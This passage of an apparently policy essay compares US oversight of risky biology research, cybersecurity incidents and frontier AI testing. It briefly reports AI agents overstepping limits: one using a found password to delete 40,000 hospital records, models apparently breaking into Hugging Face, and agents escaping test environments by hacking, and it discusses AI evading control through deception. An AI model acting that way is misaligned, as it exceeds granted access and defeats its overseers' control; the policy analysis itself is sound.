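It did lead to new rules. On 29 March 2012 the government issued its first policy on "dual-use research of concern", which required agencies to review any work they funded that involved both one of 15 agents and one of seven kinds of experiment.

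### The accidents of 2014

In June 2014 staff at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta sent colleagues anthrax that they wrongly believed they had killed. They may have exposed as many as 75 people, though nobody fell ill. On 1 July a scientist found vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room on NIH's campus in Maryland, although only two laboratories in the world were officially allowed to hold the virus. CDC then disclosed that one of its flu laboratories had sent a poultry laboratory a sample contaminated with H5N1 months earlier. The agency's director, Thomas Frieden, closed two laboratories and halted shipments from the high-containment ones.

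The most far-reaching restriction applied to experiments meant to make germs more dangerous, though none of these mistakes involved one. On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for some *gain-of-function* research, which gives a germ new properties. The pause covered work that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more transmissible in mammals. By NIH's later count, it halted 21 projects, 10 of which the agency then allowed to continue.

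Some scientists had for a while been linking laboratory accidents to the danger of creating new viruses. In July 2014 a group including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch pointed to the accidents and called for limits on creating viruses that could start a pandemic. They reasoned that if the best federal laboratories could mishandle anthrax and bird flu, one of them might eventually mishandle something worse. I find no flaw in that reasoning as far as it goes.

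 The timing also suits the lobbying explanation, because the group had its case ready before the accidents made people listen.

The White House then asked the biosecurity board to advise on what should follow the pause, so a body set up to deal with misuse was now advising on a problem about accidents. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. From then on, a health department panel was to review any proposal likely to create a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. It reviewed only three projects in its first few years.

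### From a list of germs to a list of results

In May 2024 the Biden administration combined the dual-use and pandemic-pathogen rules into one policy for research that could do serious harm "through misuse". COGR, an association of research universities, complained that the policy vastly expanded the range of agents and experiments that needed review. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required a replacement and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research in the meantime.

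NIH gave the institutions it funds until 30 June 2025 to search their own work for such projects, according to the University of Maine's *Research Compliance* page. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, counts 40 paused projects. About half are on tuberculosis, an unlikely target for the search because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

The replacement policy came on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. Unlike earlier policies, which relied largely on lists of agents, this one has no such list.

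A scientist's good reasons no longer exempt work like that in the H5N1 papers, because a substantial risk of a banned outcome now counts just as much as an attempt to produce one. A footnote does tell reviewers to weigh the benefits of work towards vaccines and treatments. Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy, and a single national panel, which includes experts in biosafety, biosecurity and law enforcement, reviews the doubtful ones. A scientist who unexpectedly gets a banned result must stop and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A person or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

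Dropping the list has made the rule harder to apply. In the article on 虎嗅网, Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control, warns that the policy might prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, expected it to discourage all research on infectious disease. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, argued for spending on safer facilities and training instead of a ban. The policy gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance and institutions until mid-January 2027 to set up review panels. According to UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the projects paused in 2025 will stay paused until NIH has its own requirements in place.

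NIH is also rewriting the accident rules. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, would replace the Guidelines and cover natural germs and toxins as well as engineered ones. It would apply to all such biomedical laboratory work at any institution that receives NIH money. The penalty would still be loss of that money.

The draft borrows the idea of confidential near-miss reporting from aviation. CITI Program (2026), a research training organisation, explains that institutions would have to notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours but could voluntarily report near misses in confidence. NIH would promise not to use the voluntary reports for enforcement, provided that nobody was infected and nothing escaped. Laboratories may still be reluctant to report, because NIH funds their work and could withdraw their grants, whereas the NTSB, which investigates aviation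 accidents, has no such power.

### Ordering DNA

Someone who wants a dangerous virus may not need to steal it, because companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends, and benchtop machines can do the same inside a laboratory. The draft *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), aimed to stop "individuals with ill intent" from exploiting this trade. The guidance addressed misuse from the start, but following it was voluntary.

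*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how the government issued its final guidance as best practice in 2010 and revised it in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI then made screening a condition of federal research funding, and Trump's order of May 2025 undid that. The 2024 rules had relied on the older biosecurity system. They required suppliers to look for sequences that best matched a regulated agent, such as one on the select agent list, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

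A new US policy on DNA screening came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains how it works. Anyone with federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the DNA sequence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests the screening software and decides which sequences count as dangerous. Flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI. New benchtop machines may run only jobs that an approved screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

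The division of labour is sensible, since a standards body can judge software and the FBI can look into a suspicious customer, but there are still ways round it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays several specialists' doubts from the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that an attacker could buy short fragments from several suppliers and join them. Gronvall pointed out that the rules don't cover machines already in laboratories, and that there are other ways to alter a germ. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much so quickly.

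### Private money and good intentions

By late 2026, four main sets of American rules applied to this kind of work.

| Rules | Trigger | Who must follow them | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines, 1976 | Work with recombinant or synthetic DNA | Institutions with NIH support for such work | Loss of NIH money |
| Select Agent Program, 2002 | Having, using or transferring a listed agent | Everyone | Fines, loss of registration, prison |
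| High-risk research policy, July 2026 | A substantial risk of a banned result | Recipients of federal life sciences money | Up to five years without such money |
| DNA screening policy, November 2026 | Buying synthetic DNA or a machine that makes it | Recipients of federal life sciences money | Up to five years without such money |

Only the Select Agent Program binds a laboratory that takes no federal money, and only if it has something on the program's list. Workplace safety law protects the staff of private laboratories, but its main detailed rule on infection covers germs carried in blood.

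In December 2022 a city code officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that should have been empty. Inside was an unlicensed private laboratory with about a thousand mice and a large collection of biological samples, some labelled with the names of serious diseases. A congressional committee later criticised the CDC for declining to test the samples. In October 2023 federal prosecutors charged the man who ran the laboratory over misbranded medical tests and false statements to the regulator.

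A similar gap can exist for well-intentioned research. In January 2018 David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta published a paper on how they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA they had ordered for about $100,000. Tonix, an American drug company, had paid for the work in the hope of a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics thought the paper would help somebody make smallpox. There had been no accident or crime to investigate, and the American rules did not apply because the scientists worked in Canada with private money on a virus that was not a select agent. The July 2026 policy would not have applied either, although recreating an extinct virus is on its list of banned outcomes.

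The White House acknowledged in the policy's first footnote that stopping all such research would take new legislation. For now, institutions that receive federal life sciences money must report their privately funded gain-of-function work once a year. Institutions without federal money are strongly encouraged, but not required, to follow similar procedures.

The most developed attempt to bind private firms is again about misuse. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group ARI asked Congress for clearer authority over DNA synthesis and suggested the select agent statute as a possible basis. Two bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, address the subject, and the NTI writers want lawmakers to merge them into one that covers every supplier.

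Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the momentum for a screening law to support from industry as well as national security concerns in both parties and recent incidents. Companies that already screen their orders have a commercial reason to want a law, because they compete with firms that save money by not screening.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

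Some AI risks, like some in biology, fall between accident and misuse. A company can release a model for good reasons and find that criminals use it, just as the flu researchers might have published a recipe that others could use to do harm. An AI company's internal safety reviewers are a rough counterpart to the local biosafety committee, and they can stop a project only in their own company. Unlike those reviewers, the biosafety committee has outside members and public minutes.

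The select agent list is harder to adapt to AI. An inspector can count vials of anthrax, and a vial of anthrax remains dangerous whoever owns it. What an AI model can do depends partly on the tools and further training that people give it, and a thief can copy the model without removing anything. Somebody has to test a model to find out whether it is dangerous. That makes the July 2026 policy a closer match than the list, though the complaints about its vagueness are a warning for any AI policy modeled on it. *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells* (Tucholski, 2026) argues that even in biology, rules tied to particular organisms and sequences fit poorly with engineered cells that may not resemble any natural organism.

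The two subjects already overlap in the July policy. It does not ban purely computational work, such as designing a virus on a computer, unless certain foreign institutions or people are involved, but the ban can apply once somebody proposes to make the virus. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that, instead of a ban on the computational work, a group of federal agencies will monitor AI in biology.

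Licensing premises would carry over only partly to AI. High-containment laboratories need special buildings, and CDC knows where the registered ones are. The data centres used to train the largest models are also few and conspicuous, so inspectors could find them. Finding every computer that runs a copy of a released model would be much harder.

Biosafety also assumes that a pathogen cannot plan. A virus can evolve resistance to a drug, but it cannot predict an inspection, as a misaligned AI system might. Shah and colleagues propose treating such a system as an untrusted insider, which is closer to biosecurity checks on staff than to biosafety.

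The comparison fails most clearly on public funding. NIH can make a university keep a safety committee because the university wants its grants. The companies that build the most capable AI models get their money mainly from investors and customers, so a rule tied to research grants would bind academic laboratories but not those companies. To bind them, a government would need a statute that applies regardless of funding, as the select agent law does, or another source of leverage, such as government contracts.

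## Attacks and outages in cybersecurity

A computer outage looks much the same whether an intruder or a faulty update caused it. The Select Agent Program covers both accidents and thefts at laboratories, but most American computer security institutions exist to deal with intruders and have little to do when there isn't one. The law they work under is less clear-cut, since it often depends on whether someone had permission to access the computer, which is separate from whether they meant harm.

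### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, Morris wanted to show how poor the security of the young internet was. The worm got in by exploiting flaws in two common programs, moving between machines set up to accept each other's users, and guessing passwords.

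Morris tried to make the worm unobtrusive. Before copying itself, it checked whether the target already had a copy, because several copies would slow a machine down and eventually crash it. A defender could have blocked the worm by making a machine always report that it had a copy, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machine. Computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres. A friend at Harvard helped him send anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was too clogged to deliver them in time.

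Morris meant to break into the computers but not to crash them, and different institutions dealt with the break-in and the crashes. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up a Computer Emergency Response Team, now called CERT/CC. Its staff answered calls around the clock, collected reports of security flaws and told people how to fix them. They had no authority over anyone, and Morris's intentions didn't affect their work, because the flaws needed fixing either way.

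Morris's intentions mattered a good deal to the prosecutors. In 1990 a jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

The offence applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby damages information or prevents others from using it. Morris argued on appeal that "intentionally" covered both the access and the damage, so the government had to prove that he meant to stop people using their machines. The Second Circuit held that it covered only the access. Congress had put "knowingly" before both parts in the 1984 version of the law, but in 1986 it changed the word to "intentionally" and used it only before the access. The Senate committee had also explained that it wanted to spare people who access somebody else's files by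 mistake. Morris had some evidence on his side, since the same committee described the offence as aimed at those who intentionally damage data, and the House committee called it "malicious damage". The judges thought the wording and structure of the statute outweighed these remarks.

That reading fits the law's origins. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2020) repeats the story that President Reagan saw the film *WarGames* and asked advisers whether its plot was possible. The teenager in the film, too, breaks into a computer on purpose, but he mistakes the military system for a game and almost starts a nuclear war by accident.

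Congress rewrote the damage offence in 1994 and 1996, and it now has three grades. Someone who intentionally causes damage by sending a program or command faces up to ten years in prison for a first offence. Someone who intentionally breaks in and recklessly causes damage faces up to five. If the damage was neither intended nor reckless, the break-in is still a crime, punishable by up to one year. Intent to do damage now mostly determines the maximum penalty. A prosecutor today could probably call Morris reckless, because he had built the check for existing copies to avoid crashing machines and then weakened it.

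*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) notes that no court has yet decided how to measure intent under this law when an AI system breaks in.

### SolarWinds and CrowdStrike

The American government treats an attack differently from an outage, as two software updates sent out four years apart show. Customers installed each update because they trusted the company that made it.

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells a program called Orion that monitors computer networks. Hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service were inside the company's network as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. They hid a back door in genuine Orion updates. Nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, and the hackers then chose a much smaller number of them to spy on. Industrial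 Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents* reports that nine federal agencies were among the victims. The security company FireEye found the intruders in its own systems in November 2020 and traced them to Orion.

On 13 December 2020 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the affected software. Within days the government had formed a coordination group of CISA, the FBI and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, with help from the National Security Agency. The FBI could get search warrants, the intelligence agencies could look for the culprits abroad, and CISA could give orders to other civilian agencies, though not to private companies. But GAO found that the agencies were often slow to share information, and that some had not kept the records investigators needed. The group stood down in April 2021 because,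 according to the White House's *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021), many more organisations had patched their systems and the number of victims had fallen.

CrowdStrike, also based in Texas, sells a program called Falcon that watches for intruders. It runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a small configuration file that required 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, it accessed memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, a company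 that models such losses for insurers, estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion.

No federal agency was responsible for finding the cause of the outage. CISA passed on CrowdStrike's repair instructions and warned that criminals were posing as helpers. CrowdStrike investigated itself, hired two outside firms to check its code and processes, and published its technical findings on 6 August. A House subcommittee questioned one of its executives in September. The Department of Transportation opened an investigation backed by legal powers, but it concerned Delta's treatment of passengers. In June 2025 the company disclosed that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, had asked for information about the outage and some of CrowdStrike's sales.

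The Russian attack put spies inside nine agencies, which was clearly more serious for national security than a day of computer failures and would justify a larger response. But that difference doesn't explain why the government investigated the CrowdStrike outage so little. The outage stopped more machines than the Russians reached, and it showed that one company's mistake could ground aircraft and delay surgery.

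In civil court the two companies ended up in similar positions. No Russian officer has stood trial over SolarWinds. The company, itself a victim, paid $26 million to settle a claim by its shareholders. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024 but allowed a claim about statements on security to proceed, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025, and its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), cites only the agency's discretion.

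Shareholders, passengers and Delta all sued CrowdStrike. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta proceed with claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. Delta says it had turned off automatic updates and never agreed to this one, so CrowdStrike had no permission to put the file on Delta's computers. A law written for hackers can therefore apply to a supplier that nobody accuses of wanting to harm its customer.

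### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government tried to create an accident investigator for cybersecurity. In May 2021, prompted by the SolarWinds hack, President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, loosely modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board. Its members were officials and private security specialists who kept their ordinary jobs. The board could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents, and Congress did not grant it that power when the department asked.

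Biden's order directed the board to review SolarWinds first. The board instead examined a flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software tool, because, officials said, others had already studied SolarWinds closely. Its second report was about Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers.

The board's third report, in April 2024, most resembled an air crash investigation. Chinese hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The board asked why an old key still worked and why Microsoft had not noticed the theft, questions that an inquiry meant only to identify the culprit could have skipped. It concluded that a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft had let the hackers in.

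On 20 January 2025, the first day of the second Trump administration, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was partway through a review of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, and never finished it.

The board's remit covered "significant cyber incidents", which an earlier presidential directive defined by the danger to computers and the harm that might follow, without mentioning malice. The board could therefore arguably have investigated the CrowdStrike outage. However, all of its reviews concerned either an attack or a flaw that attackers were exploiting. Although the written rule did not require it, the people choosing the cases sorted events by intent, perhaps because most of them had spent their careers fighting hackers.

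### Whether an outage counts

Reporting rules could fill part of this gap, because an agency that hears about every serious failure can look for patterns whatever the cause. In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). It will require organisations such as hospitals, banks and power companies to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

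CIRCIA covers an occurrence that actually jeopardises a computer system or the information on it "without lawful authority". CISA's proposed rule of April 2024 adds that the incident must have a substantial effect, such as stopping the organisation's business, and that it counts "regardless of cause". That phrase includes any method of attack, old or new, direct or through a supplier, but not events that happened with permission.

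The law also excludes anything that somebody did in good faith at the request of the system's owner or operator. CISA gives the example of a contractor who misconfigures a customer's device by mistake and causes an outage. An ordinary faulty update would probably fall outside the law for the same reason, because customers ask their security company for updates. (If Delta is right that it had refused this one, the answer for Delta is less obvious.)

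An organisation that does not know the cause must report if it reasonably believes that somebody may have acted without authority. Once it is certain that nobody did, it has no duty to report. On the morning of 19 July 2024, an airline with thousands of crashed computers could reasonably have suspected an attack. By that afternoon the cause was widely known, and most of the 72 hours allowed for reporting remained.

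The test is about authority, so it can treat the same loss differently even when nobody intended it. In the hospital case, an AI agent deleted 40,000 records. The agent had no right to use the password it found, so the hospital would probably have to report the deletion whether or not a criminal had ordered it. If the hospital had given the agent access to tidy up its files, and the agent had deleted the same records by mistake, the good-faith exclusion would probably apply, although the patients would be equally badly off.

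By contrast, the European Union's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services, even if no one acted unlawfully. Organisations must therefore report outages whatever the cause. Their first warning, due within 24 hours, must state, where applicable, whether they suspect a malicious act.

CISA missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the American rule and held town halls in June 2026 to hear from industry again (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). The final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026. Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that the text is not public, so CISA may have changed the details of what counts as an incident, although the words "without lawful authority" come from Congress. The rule was still awaiting approval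 on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

### Who paid for NotPetya

Insurers also sort events by cause. Property policies have long excluded war because a war can ruin so many customers at once that no insurer could pay them all. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 27 June 2017, American courts had to consider whether that exclusion covers cyberattacks.

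Hackers planted the NotPetya malware in an update to M.E.Doc, accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes. It spread from Ukraine to companies worldwide. Infected computers displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not help because the malware had no working way to restore the files. The White House later put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

Merck, the American drug company, had an office in Ukraine that used the software. NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within 90 seconds, and more than 40,000 in the end. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies worth $1.75 billion that covered all risks not specifically excluded. The insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was the work of the Russian government. The policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its armed forces.

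A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021. No court had ever applied such an exclusion to similar facts, and insurers had kept the old wording for years after learning that states carried out cyberattacks. An appeal court agreed in May 2023, when the remaining insurers had about $700 million at stake. It held that the exclusion required some kind of military action, and that an attack on a company supplying accounting software to civilian customers did not qualify, whoever launched it. The insurers appealed to the state's supreme court but settled on private terms in January 2024, shortly before the hearing. Mondelez, the food company, had already settled a similar dispute with Zurich over a claim of about $100 million.

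NotPetya is good evidence against giving too much weight to how an attack is framed. In June 2017 most people took it for a criminal extortion scheme. In February 2018 the British and American governments blamed the Russian military, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six of its officers. The description had moved from crime to something close to war, backed by two governments, but the insurers still lost. Who paid depended on the wording of the contract, which the courts interpreted against the insurers that had written it.

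The insurers responded by changing the wording. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, required its members to exclude certain state-backed attacks from specialist cyber policies that began or renewed from 31 March 2023. The exclusion must at least cover attacks that seriously damage a state's ability to function or defend itself. It must also set out how the parties will decide whether a state was responsible. Under one set of model clauses, the main evidence is whom the government of the country where the computers are located blames for the attack. If that government has not said who was responsible, the insurer may rely on a reasonable inference.

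The new clauses make an official description of an attack matter much more. A government may avoid naming a culprit for diplomatic reasons, or take months to do so, while the policyholder waits to learn whether it is covered. The insurer would have strong reason to press the government to name a state, while the policyholder might prefer that it say nothing.

### The first description

Attribution, or establishing who was behind an attack, is slow because attackers hide their locations and copy one another's methods, so people first describe an incident long before attribution is complete.

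| Event | First public account | Fuller account | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Criminal ransomware, 27 June 2017 | Britain and the United States blame the Russian military, 15 February 2018 | Nearly eight months |
| SolarWinds | FireEye reports a break-in by a state's hackers, 8 December 2020 | The United States names Russia's foreign intelligence service, 15 April 2021 | Four months |
| CrowdStrike | The company says that a faulty update is to blame, 19 July 2024 | The company publishes its technical findings, 6 August 2024 | Under three weeks |

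The agencies had to act before the fuller account was available. The SolarWinds coordination group began work in December 2020 and stood down within days of the official attribution. On the day of the CrowdStrike outage, the company's chief executive announced that it was not a cyberattack, and no criminal investigation of the crash followed. Both incidents were described correctly at first, so the facts alone, rather than the descriptions, could explain who took charge. The first description of NotPetya was wrong for months, which shows the risk of relying on early descriptions.

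Computer security has no equivalent of aviation's rule for handing over an investigation when the first description of an event is wrong, because it has no standing accident investigator to hand a case over or take it back. If the FBI closes a computer security investigation, as it closed its investigation of TWA 800, there are no engineers with a legal duty to publish who would continue the work.

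An AI agent makes it harder to decide whom to call in the early hours of an incident, as in the hospital case. Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had broken into its systems and carried out about 17,000 actions with little or no human direction. According to Cohen and colleagues, OpenAI identified its own models as the intruders only days later. Until then, anyone deciding whom to call had Hugging Face's account but not OpenAI's.

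CISA's new reporting form, announced on 9 November 2026, could shape the first account of an incident. Mascellino describes questions about whether the incident involved malware, trickery, hacking techniques or an insider threat, and the form uses a standard vocabulary for adversaries' behaviour. These questions suit most of the incidents CISA sees, but a hospital employee reporting an AI agent that nobody had sent would have to describe it in the same terms as a human intruder.

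## How misuse brought in the security agencies

In October 2023, the White House assigned the Commerce Department, which mostly deals with trade and technical standards, to track the most capable AI models. By the summer of 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, was deciding which models needed special attention. Fear of hackers explains much of the change, but it doesn't explain why the NSA later published advice about AI agents that hackers had not deployed.

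### Three dangers and a civilian department

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It covered "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of how a model might do this: by making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws, or by evading human control through deception. The first two are most obviously misuse risks, but the same rules covered the third, which could happen without anyone misusing the model.

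Companies building such models had to give Commerce the results of their safety tests and explain how they were training and protecting the models. Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The scheme was civilian and covered loss of control, but to compel companies to report, it needed the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president direct industry for national defence.

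Much of the technical work went to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. NIST asked the public how it should test AI systems, and IAPS, a nonprofit research institute, replied with its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (2024). NIST also housed the new US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to their major models before and after release. The civilian system was not especially open. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not require anyone to publish the test results and left out other frontier companies.

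The NSA already had a role in testing AI models. In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum that made NIST's AI Safety Institute the main contact for companies willing to have their models tested, but gave classified tests of hacking ability to the NSA and tests for nuclear risks to the Energy Department. Biden spoke readily of AI safety, and presumably chose the NSA because it knew more about hacking than NIST did.

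President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule the previous September but never finished it. Party politics is enough to explain the revocation, since there was no new evidence about the models that week.

### The institute loses "Safety"

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, yet most of the centre's new duties concerned national security. It was to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, and to look for back doors in foreign AI systems. The announcement did not mention models that evade human control.

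The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), this time because Trump ordered the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's rush to comply. The NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center.

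The centre's management also changed, though less visibly. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, the administration was planning in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, whom Lutnick had reportedly invited to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

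CAISSI still consults the public. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) has been open for comment since late November. It concerns "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, which is mainly a question about misuse.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. In it, he rejects "overly burdensome regulation" but accepts that advanced AI raises new national security concerns.

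Section 2 is about defending computers. CISA had 30 days to issue binding directives to civilian agencies and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could voluntarily coordinate how they search for software flaws and release patches.

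Section 3 gives the lead on models to the Treasury, the NSA (on behalf of the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department) and CISA (on behalf of Homeland Security). They must consult Commerce, acting through NIST, as well as the National Cyber Director and the science adviser. They had 60 days to develop classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

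The order leaves that determination to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, as appropriate, other officials from the Department of War. Commerce is not on this shorter list. The wording could mean that the director sets only the threshold, but the law firm Ropes & Gray describes the NSA as a gatekeeper and notes that it is unusual for an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, to lead the evaluation of commercial AI.

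The NSA can designate a model for having a certain capability, even if nobody has misused the model or plans to. The tests measure hacking ability because of worry about misuse, and the NSA probably runs them because it has experience in this area.

The steps after a designation are voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model still in development would qualify, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners. Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

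Handing over a model is voluntary, but a company cannot refuse the designation. The government also need not tell the company about the assessment, because the order requires it to share results only "as appropriate". Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, who runs the pro-technology Abundance Institute, objecting that the NSA applies "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest".

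Companies may also find it hard to refuse the voluntary part. *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June the White House publicly urged Meta to submit its models, as OpenAI, Google and others already did. Ropes & Gray expects that if most companies join a framework, it will become the standard for judging those that stay out.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
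|---|---|---|
| Who leads on models | Commerce | Treasury, the NSA and CISA; the NSA's director makes the determination |
| Dangers that define a covered model | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattack, evasion of human control | Cyber capability |
| Threshold | Published: at first, the amount of computing used in training | Classified |
| What developers must do | Report to Commerce | Nothing, but they may offer early access |

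A rival explanation for the voluntary design is that Trump lacked the legal power to require review. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck calls voluntary review "the legal ceiling" on what a president can do without Congress, because existing national security laws offer no obvious way to make a company submit a model. Biden's order fits this explanation, since it required companies to send reports and test results but not models. If Hogue-Spears is right, calling AI a security problem changed which agencies were in charge without giving them much more power.

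Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, under existing identity, computer and wire fraud laws. It covers "employing AI agents" to take data that someone then uses unlawfully. This wording implies that a person is using the agent, but Ropes & Gray advises companies to check what their agents can access, in case a prosecutor treats an agent's unauthorised access as the company's own.

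### What a hacking test leaves out

The NSA's test would not flag a model that is mediocre at breaking into computers, even if it gave a novice excellent help with growing a dangerous virus, manipulated its users, or hid its mistakes from its developer.

Loss of control is harder to test for. The agents that escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 did so by hacking, so a test of hacking skill probably identifies many of the models that could escape. But a high score does not show whether a model would try to escape without being asked. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous AI system. That oversight depends largely on the people and procedures around a model, and two companies could supervise equally skilled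 models very differently.

The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting AI from attack. It also notes that major developers might not take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find a problem. If the government collects sensitive details about many companies' models, those records become an attractive target for spies.

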